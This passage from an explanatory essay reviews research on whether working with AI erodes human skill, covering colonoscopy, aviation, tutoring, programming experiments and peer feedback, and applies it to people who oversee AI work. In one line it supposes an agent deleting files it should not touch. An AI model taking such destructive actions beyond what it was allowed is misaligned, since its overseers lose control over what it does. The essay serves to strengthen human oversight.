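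| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | After removal, if each doctor had kept their first rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 35.8% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 29.0% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but after it was removed, they did almost exactly as well as their original rates would predict. The last column makes this comparison by applying each doctor's original rate to the number of colonoscopies they did after removal. Without this correction, the group seems to have kept over half of the gain, because the doctors with higher detection rates did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors did slightly worse than their original rates would predict, by an amount well within chance.

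Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill, but the fixed order of the phases makes this hard to establish for the less experienced group. On average, about 17 months separated their colonoscopies in the first phase from those in the last, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Learning may not have hidden much, though, since earlier research found that trainees' adenoma detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely. The published comparison of the two phases seems to account for which doctor did each examination but not for these differences between patients. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the tool was removed.

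The result for experienced doctors is firmer, and they are the group to compare with the Polish study. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval was 0.53 to 0.89. A true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both intervals, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

### What could explain the disagreement

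The two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian one left out anything under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have detected the same loss.

The doctors may also have relied on their tools to different degrees. Norway's experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively. Doctors who never relied on the AI would perform about as well after it was removed.

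Pedersen and colleagues emphasise when the researchers measured unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while in Norway the tool had been removed. A habit of waiting for the AI's box might persist while doctors still see it on some days, and fade once they no longer do. Researchers could check this by looking for a dip in unaided performance in the first weeks after removal, which an average over the whole phase could hide.

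Evidence from Japan complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that the patients examined with and without AI were similar. Unaided detection didn't decline, and doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. The study included 53 doctors, far more than in Poland or Norway, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Alternating between AI and unaided work therefore doesn't always cause a lasting decline, although the Japanese doctors' performance could have dipped in the first three months and then recovered.

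The Japanese study has its own problems. It covered only one hospital, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included none.) Critics in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) point out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, where invasive cancers were more than twice as common. The critics suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But a gap that large could also mean that the matching failed and sicker patients went to the rooms without AI.

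The basic weakness of all this research is that it observed few doctors. Thousands of colonoscopies give a precise estimate of how one group of doctors performed, but how well that estimate applies to other doctors depends on how many were observed and how much their reactions varied. In Norway, three of the experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases and three got worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy, where a short-term fall in unaided detection is plausible but a permanent loss of skill has little support.

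### Trainees who learned with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that new doctors in Kraków who had trained with an AI detector later detected more lesions without AI than those who had trained without it. This is the opposite of never-skilling, the worry that beginners who train with AI won't develop the skill themselves. The group was small, with three doctors trained with AI and three without, all of whom had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In a retrospective review of each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and easier to overlook.

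Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the tool's false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every box, including the wrong ones, may get into the habit of examining the bowel wall carefully. The AI-trained doctors did spend about a minute longer looking, though 38% of the data on time spent was missing.

The paper gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection, but the calculation treats 6,000 patients as independent evidence about training, when there were only six doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway had first-phase rates ranging from 22% to 46%. If new doctors in Kraków varied as much, the difference between two averages of three doctors would have a standard error of about 7 points, larger than the observed difference. Different mentors may also have taught the two groups, and nobody recorded how good the trainees were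 before they finished. The study is a reason to doubt that training with AI must produce never-skilling, but it is weak evidence that AI makes better doctors.

### Pilots' manual and mental skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan describe a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand. A pilot may still be able to hold the aircraft steady but have more trouble working out where it is and what should happen next. Gan and Gan also cite research by Arthur and colleagues (1998) in which unused skills faded faster on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Overseeing AI is almost entirely mental work, so aviation is, if anything, a worrying precedent.

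Other researchers have looked at how recently pilots had flown by hand. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that recent flying experience was related to airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot guides the aircraft down towards the runway. Recent practice was a better predictor of performance than total flying experience or time since flight school.

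In their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and his co-authors cite Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. The study's finding is weaker than that, because pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as the routes they fly or how much they enjoy flying manually, and a single test can't show that anyone has declined. To show that practice made the difference, a trial would have to change how much pilots flew by hand and then test them again.

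In 2013, without waiting for such a trial, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand. Employers who tell their overseers to keep practising could easily have the same trouble knowing how often they do.

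### When support agents and accountants lost their software

The most favourable evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a firm that introduced a generative AI assistant, which suggested replies during live customer conversations. As Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, with larger gains for newer and less skilled agents. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also started to communicate more like the firm's better performers.

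Outages are a useful natural experiment because workers don't choose when they happen. But they only show what people can do just after losing the tool, not what they would remember a few months later. The outage evidence also comes from one kind of work at one firm, and Tsipursky calls it suggestive. Solving more problems per hour is also different from noticing when the assistant's suggestion is wrong.

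In a much less encouraging case, published in 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lack of practice is a much more plausible cause here than in colonoscopy, because the software had done those tasks for years. But this is a single case without a comparison group, and any accountants who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the tasks.

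### Which cases resemble AI oversight

The clearest difference between the accountants and the support agents is how much of the work they kept doing themselves. The agents still read what the customer wrote, decided what to send and saw how the customer responded, while the accountants' software did the routine tasks for them. Tsipursky suggests that seeing customers' responses helped the agents learn, though no experiment has isolated the effect of this feedback in these jobs. Doctors usually get no such feedback when they miss an adenoma.

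The form of the help may also matter. A suggested reply is an example of good work, which an agent can remember and use with the next customer. A box on a screen shows where one polyp is but not how to find another. This could be why the less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI but had no measurable gain once the AI was removed.

In one respect, customer support is the closest match to AI oversight, because the agents checked an AI system's drafts before sending them. An overseer who edits drafts all day may well pick up good habits from them. But the same work could cause mis-skilling, which might not show up in the number of problems solved per hour.

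Colonoscopy is a better guide to the ability to catch errors. Like a doctor looking for adenomas, someone who reviews code with an automated checker searches for occasional faults and may never hear about the ones they miss. The Polish study suggests that such a reviewer could start missing more faults without the checker within months, probably because they search less carefully. The comparison isn't perfect, since doctors inspect a patient rather than something an AI has made, and they still do most of the examination themselves.

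Programmers who now review code instead of writing it are in a similar position to the accountants in their ability to write code, and a study lasting a few months could easily miss what they will have lost after ten years. People who approve an agent's actions have more in common with pilots, because they have to keep track of what the system is doing and what it will do next. If Casner and colleagues are right, that kind of thinking may fade before routine skills do, so an approver who can still type every command correctly may no longer be able to tell whether the agent should be running it.

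## Attempting the task before the AI answers

The customer support agents may have kept some of their gains during outages because they were still doing much of the job themselves, but field studies can't confirm this. Several experiments come closer to testing it by letting some people get answers from an AI while others work alone, then testing everyone without the AI. Most lasted an hour or less, so they provide better evidence of how people fail to acquire a skill than of how they lose one over years.

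### Why producing an answer teaches more than receiving one

People who work out an answer instead of just following a written one have to retrieve facts and methods from memory, which makes both easier to retrieve next time. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who retrieve or generate an answer do better later than people who read a solution.

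Attempts also lead to mistakes, which are useful if people discover them. A programmer whose code crashes has to work out which of their beliefs about it was false, and may then recognise the same fault in code an AI has written.

An attempt can also reveal what a person doesn't know. Suppose a reviewer tries to describe how a payment system should handle a refund request that arrives twice, and can't. If they had read the AI's solution first, it might have seemed obvious, and they might not have noticed the gap in their knowledge.

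The attempt doesn't have to succeed, but a failed attempt probably teaches little unless the person then sees a correct answer or an explanation. A complete beginner may also have no relevant knowledge to recall.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The best-known experiment took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised.

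The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with an open chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor was instructed to give hints instead of answers, and to withhold help until the student had shown their own work. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both supplied by teachers.

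The scores in the table are out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average score of the students without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, which amounts to 5.4 points because the average was low. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam scores. Its estimated effect was a loss of 0.4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The tutor therefore prevented the harm but didn't measurably improve learning. Employers shouldn't assume that a well-designed assistant also trains the overseers who use it.

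Students seem more likely to have copied the open chatbot's answers without thinking about them than to have learned its mistakes, which would be mis-skilling. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem. If students had learned its mistakes, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions had led the chatbot to use a faulty method, but the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* found no clear sign of this. Students' most common request was simply for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also hurt their practice scores about as much as its errors of method, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch.

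The students didn't notice the effect on their learning. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the correct solution and tended not to reveal it, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from making students attempt the problem first.

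Some evidence of similar harm comes from outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over those years could have contributed to these declines.

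### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the full results of Anthropic's experiment with 52 programmers, which is closer to oversight work. The programmers had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept running alongside other functions, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

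The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI users weren't significantly faster, but all of them finished the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic has described them as mostly junior. The AI group did worse on average at every level of experience.

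The gap was widest in debugging, probably the most important skill in the quiz for a reviewer, and smallest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin didn't plan this comparison in advance, but they plausibly attribute the result to the errors people ran into during the tasks. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some were just typing mistakes, but fixing others required an understanding of Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a program creates an asynchronous operation and never waits for it to finish. Programmers who saw this warning had to learn how such operations work in order to fix the problem, while people who received working code never saw it.

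The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
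| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People chose these patterns themselves, so the results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. Those who wanted to understand Trio may have asked more questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

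Still, those two people are relevant because they started with the AI's code, as a reviewer has to. If a larger experiment confirmed their result, it would suggest that people can learn from an answer they have already seen if they then work hard to understand it. The effort has to go into understanding, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it. The people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code got the lowest scores and took the longest, which is a concern for reviewers who routinely ask a model whether its code is correct.

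The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. They had also been told to work as fast as possible and didn't need Trio for their jobs. Programmers who expected to maintain the code might have used the same assistant more carefully.

### What happens when the help disappears

People who get used to quick answers may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in all, the first two on fractions and the third on reading comprehension. In each, an AI that could give complete answers became unavailable without warning before the last three problems, which participants could skip.

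| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first because it tested everyone without AI at the start and excluded those who couldn't solve any problems. With the screening flaw fixed, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The effect on persistence is therefore less certain than the effect on performance.

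In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI. The control group, who had no AI, solved 77%. Ignoring an AI shouldn't teach people more than not having one, so those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

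The researchers suggest that after an AI has solved problems in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than it used to, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. They took the test immediately, so the effect could have worn off within hours.

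*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the price of AI help. Its 124 participants used clues to arrange six objects in order, and in the middle phase some could pay to reveal an object's position. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, people who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute. Those who could buy expensive help improved by 1.66, and those who could buy cheap help by 1.32. The researchers set the prices at random, so who chose to ask for help can't explain these differences, but the evidence for them is weak. In the last phase, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the group without AI.

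The share of time people spent reasoning before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests didn't. For an otherwise average person, one more minute of reasoning alone during the 20-minute middle phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. People chose when to ask, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the improvement. If it did, software would improve people's performance more by delaying help than by limiting the number of requests.

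People who score well with an AI's help can score poorly without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant ended a round holding an average of 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without one, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the assistant. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse on their own (a correlation of −0.31). The AI may have held back their learning, or the weakest players may have relied on it most.

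### Showing people how they use the AI

Maier and colleagues tried to change how people used an AI without restricting it. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if someone asked for one. After each problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. It was a short note on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had solved the problem alone or with guidance, but only one point if they had asked for the complete answer.

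| During practice | Score on the unaided test |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 65% |
| AI only | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 67% |
| AI with points scheme | 58% |
| AI with both | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds of someone asking for a complete answer on a given problem, and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. The second result is only just significant, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than double. The points scheme didn't significantly change either outcome, though people who had it used the assistant less.

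The feedback didn't stop people from asking for a complete answer once, but it made them less likely to ask again. After getting one complete answer, people who received feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people who didn't. A tool for overseers could give similar feedback, for instance by telling a reviewer that they had opened the AI's verdict before forming their own in 18 of the last 20 cases.

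Access to the AI without feedback or the points scheme didn't significantly lower test scores, unlike in the earlier fractions experiments. This may be because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. But even with feedback, AI users did only about as well as people who had practised alone. As with the Turkish tutor, better design seems to have prevented a drop in scores without clearly raising them.

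### Whether it matters who goes first

Most of these experiments compare getting answers with not getting them, and don't isolate the effect of attempting the task first. *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, varied the order in an experiment with about 1,200 people. AI-written explanations taught people more than correct answers alone, and helped most when people had attempted the problem before reading them. This is the most direct support for attempting a task first, though it comes from math practice problems.

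*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task more like document review. Its 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in return for an end to lawsuits. They had to write an essay based on seven documents, some of which were irrelevant or untrustworthy. A chatbot that could answer questions about all seven was available for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

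With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start, but with 10 minutes they tended to write worse ones. Essays averaged 3.8 points with the chatbot early on, 3.5 with it throughout, and 2.75 without it. People with 30 minutes who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

People who worked alone first still benefited from AI. Among those with 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot near the end wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made a similar number of arguments. But the essays don't show how well people could do the next task. The only evidence of learning is weak, and comes from a recall test taken immediately afterwards.

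### Recording a first verdict

These results support having overseers record their own verdict, or a sketch of the right answer, before they see the AI's output. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which uses interface features to make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer.

The rule is easiest to apply when the AI gives an opinion on something the overseer has to examine anyway. For instance, the people who fact-checked Gemini's sentences could choose a label and write down their main reason before the software showed them the AI rater's label. This adds little work and keeps the AI from influencing their first verdict, which they can still change after seeing the AI's reasons.

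When the AI has produced the work, overseers can't judge it before seeing it, but they can first write down what they expect. A lawyer could list the protections a client needs before opening the AI's draft contract. A programmer could note which parts of the system a change should affect and how it might fail. Writing even a few lines would require them to recall some of what they know. It might also help them catch omissions, which were the hardest planted errors to find in Litvak's test of AI reviewers. A lawyer is more likely to notice that a clause is missing from a polished contract if it is on their list.

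Writing the verdict down matters because people who have seen an answer can easily believe they would have thought of it themselves. Written verdicts also record an overseer's unaided judgments, and with enough adjudicated cases, both sound and faulty, the employer could use them to estimate the overseer's d′ without taking the AI away for a separate test. The estimate might be too low, though, because people may not try as hard when they know the AI's verdict comes next.

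None of these experiments tested the rule on people who oversee AI for a living. Apart from Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions, they mostly measured whether people could do a task, not whether they could find mistakes in someone else's work. Expectations for the rule should also be modest, because the guided tutor and the metacognitive feedback left people roughly level with those who had practised alone.

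### What it costs and where it doesn't work

A first attempt takes time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while those without AI took about 23 minutes, or about 18% longer. The difference would be far greater with an agent that completes a day's work in minutes, so the overseer would have time only to sketch a solution. If a sketch takes three minutes and the review takes fifteen, sketching before every review adds 20% to the overseer's time, but sketching before one review in five adds only 4%.

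Overseers don't always have extra time. Zhi and colleagues' ten-minute condition suggests that an employer who imposes the rule without relaxing deadlines may get worse work. In an emergency, such as an agent deleting files it shouldn't touch, the overseer should stop the agent before thinking about learning.

The rule also makes little sense for individual permission prompts. Someone who sees fifty in a session won't write a thoughtful prediction before each one. Asking users to sketch the steps before the agent presents its plan would be more realistic. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Someone who has thought about the right steps can also more easily notice a strange command later.

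Some tasks are too hard for the overseer to attempt. A reviewer who can't write or even outline a proof won't learn much from trying, but they might still be able to write down something smaller, such as a special case the result should satisfy. A beginner may do better to study a worked example first.

The rule is also easy to evade. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had clearer instructions, about 25% still did. An overseer could paste the task into another chatbot, or type "looks fine" and click through to the AI's verdict. Raters who are paid by the item earn more if they skip the attempt, so their employer would have to pay them for the time a real attempt takes.

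## Whether criticising and correcting outputs teaches the critic

Even an overseer who attempts some tasks first will spend most of the day judging existing work. Whether this teaches them anything probably depends on how much of the criticism they do themselves. Reviewing can involve four acts: approving or rejecting the work, locating an error, explaining it, and repairing it. Many overseers do only the first, such as someone who clicks yes or no on a permission prompt or a rater who picks one of two answers. Writing a critique also requires locating the error and explaining what is wrong and why.

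### One faulty function, four acts

*BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2025), a paper about a tool that generates debugging exercises, gives the example of a short function that should add up the positive numbers in a list. Its comparison is the wrong way round, so it adds up the numbers less than zero instead. For the list 1, −2, 3, it returns −2 instead of 4.

A reviewer can reject this function without understanding it if a test fails or something about it looks odd. They can also approve it after a careless test, such as an empty list or a list of zeros, for which the function correctly returns 0.

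To find the error, the reviewer has to trace what the function does. It skips 1, adds −2 and skips 3, so the error must be in the comparison.

To explain the error, the reviewer has to connect that step to the result. The comparison selects the negative numbers, so the function returns their sum. The reviewer can then predict which lists will go wrong. The sum of the positive numbers is at least zero and the sum of the negative numbers is at most zero, so they match only when both are zero, and the function fails on every list that contains a nonzero number. If a test contradicts this prediction, the reviewer learns that they misread the code. BugSpotter's exercises similarly require students to supply an input, the faulty code's wrong output and the correct output, and the tool checks their answers by running the code.

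The repair is to replace "less than" with "greater than". A reviewer can find it without understanding the fault, by swapping symbols until the tests pass, even though repair looks like the most demanding act. Someone who understood the fault would know that "greater than or equal to" works just as well, because adding zero changes nothing. Pădurean and colleagues cite earlier research which found that student programmers can easily fix a bug once they know where it is, and that the hard parts are finding it and understanding the code.

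Reviewers seem likely to learn most from locating and explaining errors. A proper test would need to assign people different tasks on the same faulty work.

### What students learn by giving feedback

Much of the research on whether critics learn concerns peer feedback, in which students comment on each other's work. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* (Huisman et al., 2019) combined 24 studies of university students. Students who took part in peer feedback improved their writing by 0.91 standard deviations more than students who got no feedback (confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), and by 0.33 more than students who assessed their own work (0.01 to 0.64). The second comparison is more relevant to critics because people assessing their own work also have to look for faults. The benefit in that comparison could be close to zero.

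Students in these schemes usually both give and receive feedback, so the averages can't show which of the two helped. Zamorano, Alqassab and Panadero (2026), in *Assessor versus assessee*, found 19 studies that compared the two roles, nine of which measured performance. Students who gave feedback did better than those who received it in four of the nine studies, and about equally well in the other five. In one of the four, primary school pupils who had reviewed other children's science writing later included more relevant information in their own than pupils who had only received reviews.

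Most of these studies were weak, averaging 5.3 out of 12 on the review's quality scale. Of three that Zamorano and colleagues consider more rigorous, one found giving feedback more beneficial than receiving it, and two found no difference. They also discuss a meta-analysis by Li and colleagues (2020) that found similar results for both roles, but it compared 20 effects for givers with only six for receivers, from different studies.

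An employer would want to know whether overseers learn more from an hour of criticising than from an hour of doing the task. Comparing people who give feedback with people who receive it can't show this.

The largest dataset covers 20,879 students on 243 courses, nearly all at universities. Yu and Schunn (2023), in *Understanding the what and when of peer feedback benefits for performance*, used it to study what predicted students' improvement from one assignment to the next. Each student submitted work, then commented on several classmates' submissions for the same assignment. Students whose comments were one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the next assignment than their earlier score would predict. The length of the comments they received made no difference (−0.01).

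The effect is small, and it may not be an effect of commenting at all. Conscientious students probably write longer comments and also work harder on the next assignment, and adjusting for one earlier score removes only part of that difference. The scores themselves came from classmates' ratings. (Schunn also co-invented the peer-review system that the courses used.)

A critic's learning is more valuable if it carries over to different work. Yu and Schunn sorted 300 pairs of assignments by how much the second resembled the first.

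| Next assignment | Association with length of comments given | Association with length of comments received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New draft of the same work | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Same genre, new topic | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Related genre | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Unrelated genre | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Yu and Schunn's results don't show the benefits of giving feedback diminishing as the next task becomes less similar, though they write in their abstract that the benefits of both giving and receiving do. The association with giving was weakest when the next task was a new draft of the same work, and it was 0.11 for an unrelated genre. When they ranked assignments by how well scores on one predicted scores on the next, the association with giving rose from 0.08 for the closest pairs to 0.13 for the most distant, while the association with receiving fell from 0.03 to −0.06. Other research does suggest that similarity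 matters. In a meta-analysis by Double and colleagues (2020), which Yu and Schunn cite, peer feedback helped more when the final test resembled the work that students had assessed, though results varied widely at every level of similarity.

Unlike most overseers, these students had just done the assignment themselves, so they could compare a classmate's solution with their own and notice where the two differed. A reviewer who has never tried to write the function, the contract or the diagnosis has no solution of their own to compare, so the results probably apply best to overseers who still do some of the work.

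### Why better critiques may not mean more learning

Classmates also rated how helpful each comment was. Helpfulness predicted the commenter's own improvement much less than length did (0.04 against 0.11). Yu and Schunn think this is because writing comments makes people construct ideas, whether or not the recipient finds the comments useful. Length might also be a better measure of effort.

Experimental evidence suggests that critiques can improve without their writers learning more about the subject. *Enhancing the Peer-Feedback Process Through Instructional Support* (Hornstein, Keller and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 studies, with 3,806 learners, that compared peer feedback with and without extra help such as training, scoring guides or sentence starters. Help with giving feedback raised the quality of the feedback by 0.72 standard deviations but had no significant overall effect on the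 learners' knowledge of the subject.

The kind of help reviewers get may affect how much they learn. Content-specific help directs them to something in the subject, such as whether the author has used a technical term correctly. Generic help might remind them to state the aim of the task, what the author did well and what to change. The two kinds improved critiques about equally (0.75 and 0.70), but only generic help significantly raised knowledge, by 0.55. Hornstein and colleagues report these results separately, and the fact that only one effect on knowledge was significant doesn't establish that generic help is better.

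If the difference is real, it could be because content-specific help replaces some of the reviewer's own thinking. If a tool told a code reviewer to check the comparison in the faulty function, the critique would improve, but the reviewer would have little left to discover. The reviewer would still have to find the fault if the tool instead asked what the function should do and which input would show that it fails.

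Employers should also be wary of long review forms. In Yu and Schunn's data, longer comments predicted more improvement when assignments had four to six rating criteria (0.13) than when they had seven or more (0.09). Reviewers with many boxes to fill may think less about each one.

### When other people's mistakes are useful

Another way to study the question is to give learners worked solutions that contain mistakes. In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Große and Renkl taught people to solve probability problems using either correct solutions alone or a mix of correct and incorrect ones. People who already knew more about the subject did better on unfamiliar problems if they had studied the mix, while people who knew little did better with correct solutions alone. Highlighting the errors helped those who knew little when they studied incorrect solutions.

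Finding a wrong step requires some idea of the right one. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) describes how beginners struggled with code written by a language model. Thirteen of the 32 participants mentioned library functions they didn't understand. One had never seen the two colons in a piece of Python that reverses a word. Somebody in that position can't tell a mistake from an unfamiliar but correct technique, and may learn the mistake.

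Peer feedback has a similar limit. Yu and Schunn cite research suggesting that students can have difficulty reviewing documents that are better than their own. Overseers of a strong model will often be in that position, though the model's work may be excellent in most places and wrong in one. A new overseer would probably do better to start by studying correct outputs and marked errors, and to search for unmarked errors only after learning what good work looks like.

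### Students debugging a model's code

The experiments closest to AI oversight have students find faults in code that a model wrote. *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes HypoCompass, a system in which the student plays a teaching assistant and the model plays beginners who need help. The student first writes a set of tests. Each simulated beginner then presents a faulty program. The student picks a test that exposes the fault and chooses an explanation from a list. If the explanation is right, the model repairs the code and highlights the change. If it is wrong, the simulated beginner says it is confused and points out how the explanation differs from what the code does.

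The human therefore locates and explains the faults, and the model repairs them. Nineteen novices used the system in a one-hour session that included tests before and after. Their scores rose by 11.7% and they finished the second test 13.6% faster. They improved more at explaining faults (15.8%) than at choosing good tests (6.1%), though they also had more room to improve at explaining, where they started at 38%, compared with 54% for choosing tests.

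The experiment had no comparison group, and people often do better on a second test because they know what to expect. Some of the practice also used the same programming problem as the first test. However, the faults in both tests were written by people and differed from those in the practice session, so students hadn't simply memorised the answers. Nobody checked what they remembered a week later. The students' confidence in their debugging also rose by 15%, which would be a problem if their skill hadn't risen as well. Ma and colleagues present the experiment as a small laboratory test and plan controlled comparisons in classrooms. An informative comparison would have some students debug, some write the same programs and some study correct solutions, all for the same length of time.

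In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on a much larger scale. In an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland, 917 students wrote prompts that asked a model for code. If the code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, so students couldn't normally finish a task by prompting alone. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully.

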